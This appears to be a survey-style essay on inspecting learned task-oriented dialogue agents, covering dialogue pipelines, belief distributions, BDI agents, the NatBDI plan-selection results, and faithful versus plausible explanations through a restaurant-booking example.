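# Inspecting a learned task-oriented dialogue agent through its beliefs and its stated reasons

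## What is a task-oriented dialogue agent, and what does it take to inspect one?

A task-oriented dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with a user to complete a specific task, such as reserving a table or changing a flight. Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *Conversational Agents*, distinguish these programs from chatbots, which make conversation on everyday topics and may answer the same question differently each time. A task-oriented agent has to give a precise answer, which it usually must first look up in a database. Its mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. For example, four people may arrive at a restaurant that has no table for them.

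Developers can write by hand what such an agent should do in each situation, but they often train that part from data instead. The trained part is a large set of numerical weights, and nobody can simply read from them why the agent gave one reply rather than another. Inspecting the agent means working out, for a particular reply, what the program treated as true and how the reply followed from it. Wahde and Virgolin link the demand for inspection to high-stakes uses, such as credit and clinical decisions, where proposed laws would give users a right to an explanation. Some designs make inspection easier by keeping what the agent treats as true in an explicit store that a person can read at every turn.

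Suppose a user asks a dialogue agent for a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre of town, and the agent finds one. The user then asks for a table for four on Thursday at 19:00, but the agent replies that it has booked the table for Tuesday. Something went wrong between the request and the reply, but we can't tell where from the reply alone.

### From utterance to reply

The conventional design is a pipeline. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides it into four components, one each for understanding the user's words, tracking the state of the conversation, choosing the agent's next move and putting that move into words.

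The understanding component turns an utterance into a structured form that records what the user wants done and the values of some slots. A slot is a named detail that the task needs, such as the day or the party size. Wahde and Virgolin explain that in the simplest systems, the program asks for each detail in a fixed order that the user must follow. With slots, the user can supply details in any order and several at once. The second request above, for example, fills the slots for party size, day and time in one sentence.

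That request does not mention Italian food, though, so the agent has to carry the earlier details forward. Teng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAinsTOD*, write this tracking step as Bₜ = DST(Cₜ, Bₜ₋₁). The tracker takes the conversation so far, Cₜ, and the previous state, Bₜ₋₁, and produces a new state by adding, changing or deleting slot values. The agent then queries its database if necessary, which returns results Eₜ, and the dialogue policy picks the next move, Aₜ = POL(Cₜ, Bₜ, Eₜ).

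The policy picks a dialogue act, which specifies the type and content of the agent's next move but not its wording. An act might be *request(day)*, *confirm(day = Thursday)* or *book(day = Thursday, time = 19:00)*. The last component turns the act into a sentence by filling in a template or using a trained model.

The mistaken Tuesday could have entered at any of these points.

| Step | What it should produce | One way for Tuesday to get in |
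|---|---|---|
| Understanding | people = 4, day = Thursday, time = 19:00 | The speech recogniser returns "Tuesday" |
| Tracking the state | The new values, plus food = Italian, price = cheap, area = centre | The user had mentioned Tuesday earlier, and Thursday never replaces it |
| Choosing a dialogue act | *book(day = Thursday, time = 19:00, people = 4)* | Thursday is full, and the policy picks another evening without asking |
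| Wording | A sentence that confirms Thursday | The booking is right and the sentence is wrong |

A readable state between the second and third steps narrows down the source of the fault considerably. If the state holds Thursday, the fault lies in the policy or the wording; if it holds Tuesday, the fault probably lies earlier. But in this formulation the policy receives the raw conversation, Cₜ, as well as the tracked state, so a person who reads only the state sees only part of the policy's input.

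The steps can also be less separate than the diagram suggests. Separately trained components pass their errors on to the next, and Teng and colleagues describe how researchers responded by training a single language model to write the state, the act and the reply in sequence, with the database results inserted along the way. The state can still be read, but it is now text that the model writes and then takes in, along with the rest of its input, when it produces the act. Other systems go straight from utterance to reply with no intermediate record. Kwan and colleagues call these more flexible but say that their black-box structure allows neither interpretation nor control, and they report that most commercial systems used the pipeline as of 2022.

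### How a policy learns

A dialogue policy can be written by hand, without any learning. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) describes the usual industrial practice of the time, in which a designer drew a flow chart with a system action at each node. A designer can foresee perhaps a hundred or a thousand situations this way. A practical system often has around 10¹⁰ possible actions, so the chart leaves out most of what could happen.

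A learned policy is usually written π(a|b), the probability that the agent takes dialogue act a given b, its record of the conversation. For some b, a policy might give 0.7 to booking, 0.25 to confirming the day and 0.05 to asking for the day again. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one act for each b.

One way to obtain these numbers is imitation. Developers collect conversations in which a competent person or program played the agent, and train a model to predict the agent's next act. This gives a usable policy quickly, but Kwan and colleagues point out that the training treats each decision separately and ignores its later effects. A model can learn that experts often confirm the day without learning what happens to a conversation when nobody does.

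When an agent learns from reward, the developer assigns a number to outcomes, and training adjusts the agent's policy to maximise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at turn t and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Williams's example is a ticket-booking agent that receives +10 for printing the correct ticket, −10 for the wrong one and −1 for every question it asks. The developer does not specify when the agent should confirm. The agent has to learn by trial and error when confirming raises its expected reward, which depends on how likely a mistake is.

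Learning by trial and error takes many dialogues. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews one method that needed around 100,000. Real users have little patience with a half-trained agent, so developers mostly use a simulated user, and the policy then partly reflects how the simulator behaves. The decisive reward also tends to arrive only at the end of a conversation, so the training algorithm has to determine which of the many turns contributed to it. A common compromise is to train first by imitation and then by reward. All of these approaches produce a mapping from belief b to action a, without written reasons for the actions.

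### A belief base and a belief distribution

The b in π(a|b) can stand for two different kinds of record. One is a belief base, an explicit store of statements that the agent treats as true. A statement is either in the store or not. The belief state is what the store contains at a given turn, for example that the food is Italian, the price is cheap, the area is the centre, the party is four, the time is 19:00 and the day is Tuesday.

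A belief distribution holds probabilities over what the user may want, in place of definite statements. Thursday and Tuesday can then both stay in play, each with a number attached. (The vocabulary is unfortunate: Young and colleagues call the distribution itself a "belief state", and so does much of the literature that they review.)

The idea comes from spoken systems, where the program can never be certain what the user said. Williams put speech recognition's error rate at 20–30% for non-trivial tasks, and found that the recogniser's confidence scores were not a reliable guide to the errors. Recognition has improved a great deal since then. Wahde and Virgolin report word error rates of 5% or less on benchmark recordings, but considerably worse results with noise and varied accents.

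When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule revises the distribution:

b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here s is what the user wanted before the turn, s′ is what the user wants now, a is the agent's last act, and o is what the understanding component returned. The sum allows for the possibility that the user has changed their mind. The likelihood P(o | s′, a) is how probable this input would be if the user wanted s′. The constant η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

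Suppose that, before it processes the booking request, the agent gives Thursday a probability of 0.6 and Tuesday 0.4, perhaps because most of its past users dined late in the week. The line is poor. The sound that reaches the recogniser has a likelihood of 0.3 if the user wants Thursday and 0.7 if the user wants Tuesday. Assume also that the user does not change their mind, so that the sum drops out. Then:

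- Thursday: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- Tuesday: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.39 for Thursday and 0.61 for Tuesday, so one unclear word has reversed the order of the two days.

With Williams's rewards applied to the restaurant example, an agent that is 61% sure of Tuesday gets an expected value of 0.61 × 10 − 0.39 × 10, or about 2.2, from booking at once. Asking "Tuesday, is that right?" subtracts 1 from the reward but leads to the correct booking either way, for a value of 9, if the agent understands the answer and only the two days in the example are possible. Booking without asking is better only when the agent is more than 95% sure, though the threshold is somewhat lower if the agent might also mishear the answer. A policy well trained on this reward would have asked for confirmation. The wrong reply in the example therefore points to more than a misheard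 word: the policy learned from something other than this reward, learned badly, or never had access to the uncertainty about the day.

The two kinds of record differ in that last case. A belief base that keeps only the most likely value stores "the day is Tuesday" and discards the 0.39. A person who opens it can see the mistake immediately, in plain terms, but can't tell that another value was almost as likely. In Williams's simulations, a policy that used the whole distribution also performed better than one that tracked a single hypothesis, and the gap widened as recognition errors became more frequent.

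A distribution may not be the better thing to inspect. Young and colleagues note that even a moderately sized system can have more than 10¹⁰ possible states, far too many to list. Practical systems therefore approximate the distribution, and often give the policy only a summary of 5 to 25 features, such as the highest probability in each slot. As a result, the recorded distribution may differ from the numbers the policy uses to choose an action.

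### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is an agent design that connects a belief base to action and separates what the agent holds true, what it wants and what it is currently pursuing. The terms come from the philosophy of human action, by way of Michael Bratman, but here they name parts of a program and don't imply that it has a mind. *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) describes beliefs as information about the environment, desires as states of affairs that the agent aims to bring about, and intentions as the desires it has committed to, usually in the form of plans under way.

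*Conv-BDI* (Walker, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to book a train and a hotel room. Both bookings are desires of the agent, but it can only work on one at a time. The one it has taken up is its intention.

A plan in this design has a goal that triggers it, a plan context and a list of steps. The plan context is the set of conditions that the agent's beliefs must satisfy before it may use the plan. In the restaurant example, a developer might write one plan for the goal of booking a table. Its context would require a known restaurant, day, time and party size, and its steps would be to call the booking service and report the result. Another plan for the same goal might apply when the day is missing, and its only step would be to ask for the day.

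Ichida and colleagues set out a simple interpreter that repeats four operations:

1. Collect events. The user's request for a table arrives.
2. Update beliefs. The store now holds a party of four, 19:00 and, in the unlucky case, Tuesday.
3. Select plans. The agent compares its plans with the current events, beliefs and intentions. The context of the booking plan holds, so that plan becomes an intention.
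4. Execute an intention. The agent books the table and tells the user, which produces new events, and the cycle starts again.

An inspector can examine each step that led to the booking. The agent booked because it selected this plan, the plan was eligible because its conditions held, and the conditions held because of particular statements in the store. In the example, the plan worked as its author intended, but the agent acted on a false belief. Wahde and Virgolin think the complexity of such BDI models arguably reduces their interpretability, although a person can still understand the parts.

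BDI is an old design, but it is still used in dialogue agents. Walker and colleagues cite one that Ichida and Meneguzzi published in 2023. They also extend the notion of belief to newer systems. They write that the parameters of a system trained end to end encode its beliefs, and that in an assistant built on a language model, the parameters and any retrieved documents encode them jointly. This may be a reasonable way to compare architectures, but a system can have beliefs in this wide sense without giving an inspector anything to read. For inspection, an explicit store of beliefs therefore matters more than whether the system is said to have beliefs.

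### Where assistants built on language models keep their state

A task assistant in 2026 is commonly a large language model that calls tools, which are outside functions that look up a record or make a booking. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement in customer service. The developer puts the company's rules into the prompt as ordinary text, and the program appends each user message, tool call and tool result. At every turn the model takes in the whole prompt and writes either a reply or another tool call.

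The agent does not store its state separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model keeps no information from one call to the next, so anything that should carry over has to go into the next prompt. The accumulated context therefore serves as the agent's state, as *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) puts it. Nothing gets lost this way, but the model has to recover the relevant facts from a longer text each time. In the restaurant case, the transcript would contain the user's "Thursday" and, some lines later, a booking call for "Tuesday". An inspector could see both but would find no entry between them showing which day the agent had understood.

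Uddin and colleagues add such an entry, at least for some facts. Their ledger is a table of records that fixed code, rather than the model, fills with the results of successful lookups. The program shows the model the ledger at every turn. In most domains, it also checks proposed changes against the ledger and blocks invalid ones, such as the return of an order that has not arrived. With the model Kimi K2.5, the success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.6% on retail tasks but fell from 90.8% to 76.5% on telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also change the shared data. The ledger stores only what tools return, so it would not include a user's preference for Thursday.

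An agent can have a complete and accurate record of the task state and still fail at the task. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested an agent on multi-step office projects in which it had to carry out each eligible step once and leave finished or cancelled steps alone. They varied only how the state reached the model. With Qwen3-235B and no step-by-step reasoning at each turn, the agent completed 38% of episodes with only the transcript and 55% with an exact checklist in the prompt. Completion rose to 84% when the model was told at each turn what the state implied, and to 98% with a gate that refused forbidden actions. Reasoning at each turn narrowed these gaps.

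In one of their logged cases, the user mentioned a finished step again without ordering a repeat, and the checklist correctly marked the step as done. The model's reply acknowledged the mark, but the model then booked the step a second time. Anyone who had read the checklist beforehand would have predicted that it wouldn't. A readable record shows what information was available to the model, but showing that the information affected the model's actions requires further evidence.

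### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

An agent is scrutable if its builders designed it so that a person can examine what it believed and why it acted. Ichida and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent needs a "scrutable mental model" for its behaviour to be transparent and its decisions explicable. The agent's beliefs show what it took to be true. To explain why they acted, some agents produce a justification, a statement in ordinary language of why the agent gave a reply.

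A justification is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the reply, and plausible if it sounds right to the person reading it. It can have either property without the other. Suppose a user clearly asks for a table on Thursday and the agent books Tuesday. If the agent says, "I booked Tuesday because the restaurant was full on Thursday," most users would accept the reason, but it is false if the agent never checked Thursday. If the agent instead says, "I booked Tuesday because I had Tuesday down as the day you wanted," the reason sounds absurd to the user, but it may be exactly what happened.

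Asking people whether a reason convinces them therefore measures only its plausibility. A better test of faithfulness is to change whatever the justification cites and run the turn again. If someone replaces Tuesday with Thursday in the belief base and the agent then books Thursday, the stored day evidently mattered. If the agent still books Tuesday, the justification is doubtful, although the stored day might have been one of two sufficient causes, with the conversation text also supplying Tuesday.

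A faithful explanation can also be more or less complete. "The belief base held Tuesday" may correctly explain why the agent booked that day without explaining why its learned policy led it to book rather than ask a question.

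## How can explicit beliefs and a learned policy be combined in one agent?

A pipeline dialogue system and a BDI agent have similar parts for taking in information, keeping a record of the situation and choosing what to do next. In *Modeling a Conversational Agent using BDI Framework*, Ichida and Meneguzzi (2023) built a task-oriented dialogue system as a BDI agent, reusing components from existing dialogue systems. They argued that pretrained language models had become increasingly accurate at recognising language but obscured an agent's reasoning and its motives for a response. They therefore combined learned components with an agent whose beliefs, desires and intentions describe its behaviour during the conversation.

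The design depends on two connections, from the user's words to beliefs and from beliefs to the agent's next move.

### From the user's words to symbolic beliefs

According to Ichida and colleagues, a function in the 2023 agent translates utterances into symbolic beliefs. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) survey 98 papers on combining machine learning with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. They report that neural networks interpret the utterances, and they list the belief format as a Python version of AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents.

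An AgentSpeak belief is a short logical statement. The request for a table could therefore enter the belief base as:

- *requested(people, 4)*
- *requested(day, thursday)*
- *requested(time, 19:00)*

Translating a neural network's output into symbolic beliefs is difficult because the network usually returns probabilities, which symbolic beliefs don't have. Agiollo and Omicini warn that networks can be unreliable or overconfident, and that getting reliable beliefs from them is not trivial. Suppose the network gives Tuesday 0.61 and Thursday 0.39, as in the earlier calculation, and the developer has set a threshold of 0.6 for storing a value. The agent stores Tuesday, the context of the booking plan holds, and the agent books the wrong day. With a threshold of 0.8, it would store no day, and the plan for a missing day would make it ask for one.

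The threshold between the network and the belief base can therefore determine whether the agent books or asks. This makes it in effect part of the policy, but a person who reads the agent's beliefs and plans will not find it there. A high threshold also doesn't help if the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to days that are wrong a third of the time. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that future agents could keep probabilities in the beliefs, or use a paraconsistent logic, which allows contradictory statements without letting every conclusion follow from them.

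Contradictions also arise when the user says something new. If the user changes the booking to Friday, the agent must add *requested(day, friday)* and remove the request for Thursday, or the belief base will support two bookings. Agiollo and Omicini distinguish this kind of belief revision, which restores consistency, from simply adding new information. They found only seven papers that applied machine learning to revision, including the one on the 2023 agent, and most of the seven focused on producing beliefs and overlooked resolving conflicts. They describe the 2023 agent as revising earlier beliefs as it interprets what the user says.

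The simplest way to update beliefs is to keep one value per slot and replace it whenever a new one arrives. This works when users change their minds, but it also lets a speech recognition error replace a correct Thursday with a wrong Tuesday. The final belief state is then the same as if the user had switched to Tuesday. To tell the two cases apart, an inspector needs the earlier belief states as well as the current one, and preferably the utterance that led to each change.

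### From beliefs to the next intention

As Agiollo and Omicini describe it, the usual BDI cycle has two stages between beliefs and action. An option generation function produces desires from the agent's beliefs and current intentions. A filter then selects the desires the agent will pursue as intentions. Desires may conflict, but the selected intentions must be consistent. For instance, an agent can have both "book the table now" and "check the day first" as options, but it can't commit to both in the same turn.

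In Ichida and Meneguzzi's agent, this selection of intentions is the dialogue policy. In the previous section, π(a|b) was the probability of dialogue act a given the record b. Here the policy chooses an intention i given the belief state B, and the dialogue acts follow from the plan that carries out the intention.

One simple way to add learning at this point is to let the beliefs determine which intentions are available, and let a trained function rank them. If C(i) is the plan context for intention i, the available set is

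A(B) = {i : B ⊨ C(i)}

where ⊨ means that the beliefs entail the conditions. A trained function f gives each intention a score, and the policy converts the scores of the available intentions into probabilities:

π(i|B) = exp(f(i, B)) / Σⱼ exp(f(j, B)), with j ranging over A(B)

Suppose training has produced scores of 2 for booking, 1 for confirming the day and 3 for asking which day the user wants. Asking may score highest because users in the training conversations often left the day out. If the agent ranked all three options, it would ask with a probability of about 0.67. But the belief base already contains a day, so the context for asking fails and the agent ranks only the other two. It then books with a probability of about 0.73 and confirms the day with a probability of about 0.27.

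An inspector could explain from the beliefs why the agent did not ask for the day, but the scores of 2 for booking and 1 for confirming come from the weights of f. The beliefs and plan contexts determine which plans apply, and the learned function f chooses among them, so the more restrictive the contexts are, the less is left to f. If only one plan ever applies, f makes no difference. If every plan always applies, the beliefs affect the choice only through f, and reading them explains very little of it.

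Intention selection can be called a dialogue policy even if a designer wrote the selection rule by hand. The learned component that Agiollo and Omicini identify in the 2023 agent is the neural network that interprets language. They also report that the agent does no online learning, so the network does not change while the agent is in use. This helps with inspection because a person who finds a misunderstood request can run it through the same network again without reconstructing earlier weights.

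The idea of training plan selection has older theoretical support. Ichida and colleagues, whose later agent holds its beliefs as ordinary sentences, cite work from 2002 that relates BDI agents to partially observable Markov decision processes, the models behind the belief distributions described earlier. In these models, an agent cannot see the true state and has to act on observations. Both kinds of agent choose actions based on their beliefs about the state, so methods that train a policy by reward can also train plan selection.

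Developers can instead train the plan contexts, an approach that Ichida and colleagues trace to work from 2010. The booking plan's written context might require a restaurant, a day, a time and a party size. A learner could then add from experience that the plan tends to fail for parties of more than eight. If the learner expresses this as a short condition, a person can read and dispute it, which is not possible with a score of 2.

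The agent's beliefs and intentions can also be used to explain its responses. In the restaurant case, an explanation could state that the agent was pursuing a booking, that the plan required a day, and that *requested(day, tuesday)* supplied one. Ichida and Meneguzzi conclude that combining BDI with recent learning techniques can produce dialogue systems that are "efficient and scrutable". Scrutability, as defined here, is a property of how the agent is built, so it would take a test with people to find out whether a restaurant manager would catch more wrong bookings by reading the agent's beliefs.

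### Other places to put the learning

A learned component can also advise the agent without controlling it. Agiollo and Omicini describe a 2021 system by Montagna and colleagues in which a decision tree, a trained sequence of yes-or-no tests, predicts what the agent should do. The prediction enters the belief base as a suggestion, and the agent decides whether to follow it or to rely on knowledge that experts wrote into its plans.

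A restaurant agent built this way might hold the belief *suggested(confirm_day)*. If it booked without confirming the day, an inspector could see that the learned component had suggested confirming and find the plan that overrode the suggestion. The agent in the scoring example leaves no such record unless the developer logs the scores. However, someone has to write rules for when to accept a suggestion. A rule that always accepts it leaves the learned component in control, even if the agent's beliefs are explicit and well organized.

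In Pierre Lison's probabilistic rules, from 2014, a person writes the structure of a rule and estimates its numbers from data. In the restaurant case, a designer could write a rule that if the user wants day d, the recogniser returns d with probability θ, and otherwise returns one of the other six days with equal probability. The designer does not know θ. Suppose the recogniser got the day right in 18 of 20 sampled conversations. If all values of θ between 0 and 1 were considered equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an expected value of (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 0.86.

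The rule uses one learned number for all seven days. A full table of which day the user wanted against which day the recogniser returned would have 49 entries, 42 of which would have to be estimated from data, and 20 conversations are too few to estimate most of them much better than guessing. The rule assumes that all mistakes are equally likely, which may be false, since "Tuesday" sounds more like "Thursday" than like "Saturday". Because the assumption is written down, a person can notice it and give the similar pair its own parameter.

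Data can supply the rules themselves too. Agiollo and Omicini see an opportunity here for inductive logic programming, a method that derives logical rules from background knowledge and from positive and negative examples. In a BDI agent, the belief base would provide the background and past interactions the examples. From bookings in which guests did or did not request a high chair, a program might derive:

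*needs(high_chair) if party_includes(child)*

Anyone can read this rule and see that it is too broad, since a twelve-year-old doesn't need a high chair. If the same generalisation had been spread across the weights of a network, people would probably have discovered it only from cases where diners didn't want the high chair. Readable rules can still be wrong, though, and an inspector has a lot to read if the learner produces several hundred of them. Agiollo and Omicini also point out that the agent would need an efficient way to find suitable examples and to judge automatically how each interaction had turned out.

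In *DORA* (2021), a system for conversations that span several domains, the learned policy outputs explicit system actions that a developer can read, such as a request for the day. Some other policies trained by reward instead choose a latent action, a list of numbers that a second network turns into a sentence. A developer who logs those numbers cannot tell from them whether the action was to confirm Tuesday or to book it.

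An explicit action helps to locate an error. If the policy chose *confirm(day = Tuesday)* and the user read "Your table is booked", the fault lies in the wording. The developer can also block a named action, for example any booking without a party size. None of this shows why the policy preferred that action. *DORA*'s output is readable where Ichida and Meneguzzi's agent adds readable grounds for the choice, and an agent could have both. (Some planning systems go further and do without a learned policy altogether, deriving each reply from the user's apparent plans and goals.)

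### What counts as a belief

All of these designs contain statements or actions that a person can read. Walker and colleagues propose a vocabulary meant to cover a wider range of conversational agents, including those with no such statements. Their Conv-BDI framework keeps beliefs, desires and intentions and adds a purpose and behavioural guidelines. One of their examples is a healthcare assistant.

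The additions are useful because some instructions fit badly under the original three headings. In the restaurant agent, "help guests to reserve tables" could be the purpose, and "never book a day that the user has not confirmed" could be a guideline. The guideline constrains how the agent may pursue any booking. It is neither information about the user nor a goal that the agent can complete.

How much force a guideline has depends on where the developer puts it, not on its label. If the developer writes it into a plan context, the booking plan is unavailable until the belief base contains *confirmed(day)*. If the developer puts the same guideline in a language model's prompt, the model may or may not act on it. In the office-task experiments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found a large gap between information that the model received and restrictions that the program enforced. An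 inspector should therefore establish where a guideline operates before relying on it to explain a reply.

Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. Walker and colleagues count a model's parameters as an encoding of its beliefs, and others do the same. Agiollo and Omicini review 46 papers on representing beliefs and classify 14 as having the model hold the agent's beliefs implicitly. An early example from 2007 used a neural network to represent what an agent believed about other agents' skills. Agiollo and Omicini comment that such networks make explicit representation cumbersome because extracting knowledge from them is difficult.

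Developers now often try to draw out a language model's implicit beliefs by prompting, for example by asking it which day the user wants. The answer is a new output from a different prompt, so it may match whatever led to the booking, or it may just be the most likely answer to the question. In a symbolic belief base, the inspector reads the same item, *requested(day, tuesday)*, that the plan context tests. For a belief in the weights, someone has to show experimentally that the answer and the booking had a common source.

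### Does readable structure cost task success?

Readable structure could lower task success, the share of conversations in which the agent does what the user wanted. Converting probabilities into statements discards information, such as the 0.39 for Thursday, and a badly written plan context can rule out the best move. A network trained end to end might also detect something that no slot records, such as a hesitant "yes". But written plans and rules supply knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to learn from many conversations, and they prevent some mistakes entirely.

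Ichida and Meneguzzi compared their BDI agent with a pipeline dialogue model, a natural choice because the two have corresponding parts. The comparison is less useful for estimating how much performance an agent loses by being readable. A conventional pipeline already tracks a state that a person can read and produces named dialogue acts, so even an exact match would show only that one readable design can perform as well as another. Estimating the loss requires a comparison with a system that has no readable intermediate steps.

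Their conclusion that such systems can be efficient doesn't settle the matter either, because an agent can learn from few examples or finish in few turns and still complete fewer bookings than a less efficient one. Ichida's (2025) doctoral thesis, *A BDI-based architecture for autonomous agents in textual environments*, which develops the later, sentence-based architecture, likewise treats the efficiency of agents and the scrutiny of their behaviour as separate challenges.

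*DORA* is closer to the question because its explicit actions can be naturally compared with latent ones. However, its full title, *Towards Policy Optimization for Task-oriented Dialogue System with Efficient Context*, indicates that it also changes the context the policy uses. If such a system outperforms an earlier one with latent actions, the improvement could come from the explicit actions, the more compact context or the training procedure. Researchers would have to vary these separately to identify the cause.

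A cleaner experiment would give every system the same understanding component, database and population of users. One system would choose among named intentions filtered by explicit beliefs, and another would use a trained policy with unrestricted access to the conversation and no readable record. Each would have to hold complete conversations, because an early error changes what the user says next, and tests of separate components miss this effect.

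The experiment would also need to be large. If both systems succeed in about 80% of conversations and each holds 1,000 of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 3.5 percentage points. With 100 conversations each, the margin is about 11 points, so the difference could be statistically insignificant even if the readable system failed one user in ten who would otherwise have got a table.

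Repeating the 2023 comparison with these controls would take some effort. Agiollo and Omicini list no public code for the agent, which is common in this literature. They found a public implementation for 38 of their 98 papers. The language components would also need replacing. A modern language model would probably make fewer mistakes in turning the user's words into beliefs, but the unstructured competitor would improve too, so the difference found in 2023 might not hold.

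The more recent results described earlier suggest that the effect of explicit beliefs on performance may vary by task. The ledger that Uddin and colleagues added to a customer-service agent helped on retail tasks but hurt on telecom tasks, where the user could change the shared data and the record of past lookups could go out of date while the agent was still relying on it. The belief that a user wants Thursday stays true until the user changes their mind. But a restaurant's free tables change whenever somebody else makes a booking, so the belief that a table is free on Thursday may be false by the time the agent acts on it. A designer can reduce the harm from explicit beliefs by having the agent check availability again just before it books.

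## What changes when beliefs are written as sentences?

With symbolic beliefs, such as *requested(day, thursday)* in Ichida and Meneguzzi's 2023 agent, developers have to define the available statements in advance, and readers have to know what each one covers. NatBDI, a later agent by Ichida and colleagues, stores its beliefs and plans as English sentences instead. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey of agent designs, describes such beliefs as better aligned with people than "dry symbolic literals".

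Sentences are easier for a person to read but harder for a program to compare. A symbolic agent can search its belief base for an exact match to *requested(day, thursday)*. If the belief is "the user would like to come on Thursday" and the plan requires "the user wants a table on Thursday", there is no exact match. NatBDI therefore uses a trained language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

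### How NatBDI selects a plan

Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI in ScienceWorld, a text environment that simulates primary-school science. The agent has no dialogue with a user. It issues commands such as "open cupboard" and receives a written description of what it can now see.

At each step, NatBDI splits the description into sentences and stores each one as a belief. The sentences cover the effects of its last action, the objects in the room and the items it is carrying.

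Developers write the plans in controlled English, which fixes a few keywords and leaves the sentences between them free. IF introduces the goal, CONSIDERING introduces the plan context, and THEN introduces the steps. For example, one plan for getting a metal pot applies when the agent is in the kitchen and sees a closed cupboard, and its steps are to open the cupboard and take the pot. A step that begins with PLAN TO sets a further goal. The plan for melting water starts with a PLAN TO step for getting the metal pot, and the agent returns to the remaining steps once it has the pot.

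To check a plan context, NatBDI uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Models for this task usually give one of three answers: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. NatBDI treats only the first answer as a yes. It pairs every context sentence with every belief and allows the plan if each context sentence follows from at least one belief:

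B ⊨ C if, for every c in C, there is some b in B such that nli(b, c) = true

Here B is the set of beliefs, C is the set of context sentences, and nli(b, c) is the model's answer when b is the premise and c the hypothesis. Ichida and colleagues work through a case with two beliefs and two context sentences:

| Plan context | Belief: "this room is called the kitchen" | Belief: "you see a cupboard, the cupboard door is closed" |
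|---|---|---|
| "you are in the kitchen" | true | false |
| "you see a closed cupboard" | false | true |

Each row contains a "true", so the agent may use the plan. If the cupboard were open, the second row would contain only "false" and the agent could not use the plan.

This rule never combines beliefs. If a restaurant agent believed "two adults are coming" and "two children are coming as well", neither sentence alone would entail "the party is four", so a plan that required a party of four would stay unavailable. How the program splits a description into beliefs can therefore matter. Ichida and colleagues print a room description in which the cupboard and its closed door appear in separate sentences, but the worked example joins them in one belief.

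The rule also ignores contradictions. Suppose a dialogue agent held both "the user wants Thursday" and "the user now wants Friday instead". The first belief alone would allow a plan for Thursday, even though the second contradicts it.

A longer belief base also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If the model wrongly outputs yes for 1% of unrelated pairs and the agent has 20 beliefs, a false context sentence passes with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming independent errors.

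### Scores with and without written plans

Ichida and colleagues used two ScienceWorld tasks. In the easier one, the agent has to find a non-living thing and put it in a given container. In the harder one, it has to melt a substance, which means finding the substance, a suitable vessel and a working source of heat. The variations, 75 for the easier task and 9 for the harder one, change where objects are or which substance to melt.

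When no written plan applies or a plan fails, NatBDI switches to a fallback policy, a neural network that Ichida and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, separately for each task. The network takes the current events and beliefs as input and returns a single action. The agent could use it for up to 50 turns.

| Task | Written plans | Average score (maximum 1) | Actions from plans | Actions from fallback | Fallback share |
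|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 50.00 | 100% |
| Find | 15 | 0.84 | 6.25 | 24.00 | 79% |
| Find | 30 | 0.98 | 9.19 | 4.00 | 30% |
| Melt | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 50.00 | 100% |
| Melt | 7 | 0.36 | 10.89 | 33.33 | 75% |
| Melt | 13 | 0.67 | 20.89 | 16.67 | 44% |

The plans greatly improved the scores, but they also contained much of the solution. Ichida and colleagues prepared them from annotated step sequences that ScienceWorld's developers provide, and generated the navigation plans with a search for near-optimal routes. The network trained on 242 episodes of the easier task and 457 of melting. Its 0.66 on the easier task is less impressive than it looks, because the environment awards 0.5 just for picking up a non-living object. The experiment shows that an agent can use English plans effectively when somebody knows what to write in them, but not how well the method would work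 for a restaurant, where users can say things that no developer expected.

### Actions that no plan context explains

The fallback shares in the last column are the fallback actions divided by all actions. With the full set of plans, the share is 4.00 / (9.19 + 4.00), or about 30%, on the easier task and 16.67 / (20.89 + 16.67), or about 44%, on melting. The fallback actions contributed 0.00 to the average score on both tasks.

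NatBDI wraps each fallback action in a one-step plan so that the interpreter can execute it like any other plan. A person reading the agent's intentions would see an ordinary English command, such as "open the freezer", but the wrapped plan has no context. The beliefs can show why the written plans did not apply, for instance because no belief entailed "the stove is working". The network's choice of the freezer over the hallway comes from its weights, so the beliefs can't explain it.

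The fallback actions were also probably distributed unevenly, which the averages don't show. Six full runs of 50 actions, spread over 75 variations, average exactly 4.00 per variation, and three full runs over 9 variations average 16.67. Ichida and colleagues report average error counts of 0.08 and 0.33, which equal 6/75 and 3/9. Written plans probably accounted for every action in 69 of the 75 easier variations. In the other six, the agent probably ran out of applicable plans and the network used up its 50 turns without scoring.

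If so, a person could trace nearly everything the agent did when it succeeded and much less of what it did when it failed. In some melting variations, for example, the stove was broken and the agent had to find another way to heat the substance. Ichida and colleagues had hoped the fallback policy would help in such cases, but it was too weak. A developer can still learn from the failures, since a context sentence that no belief entails may indicate which plan is missing.

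### Judging whether one sentence follows from another

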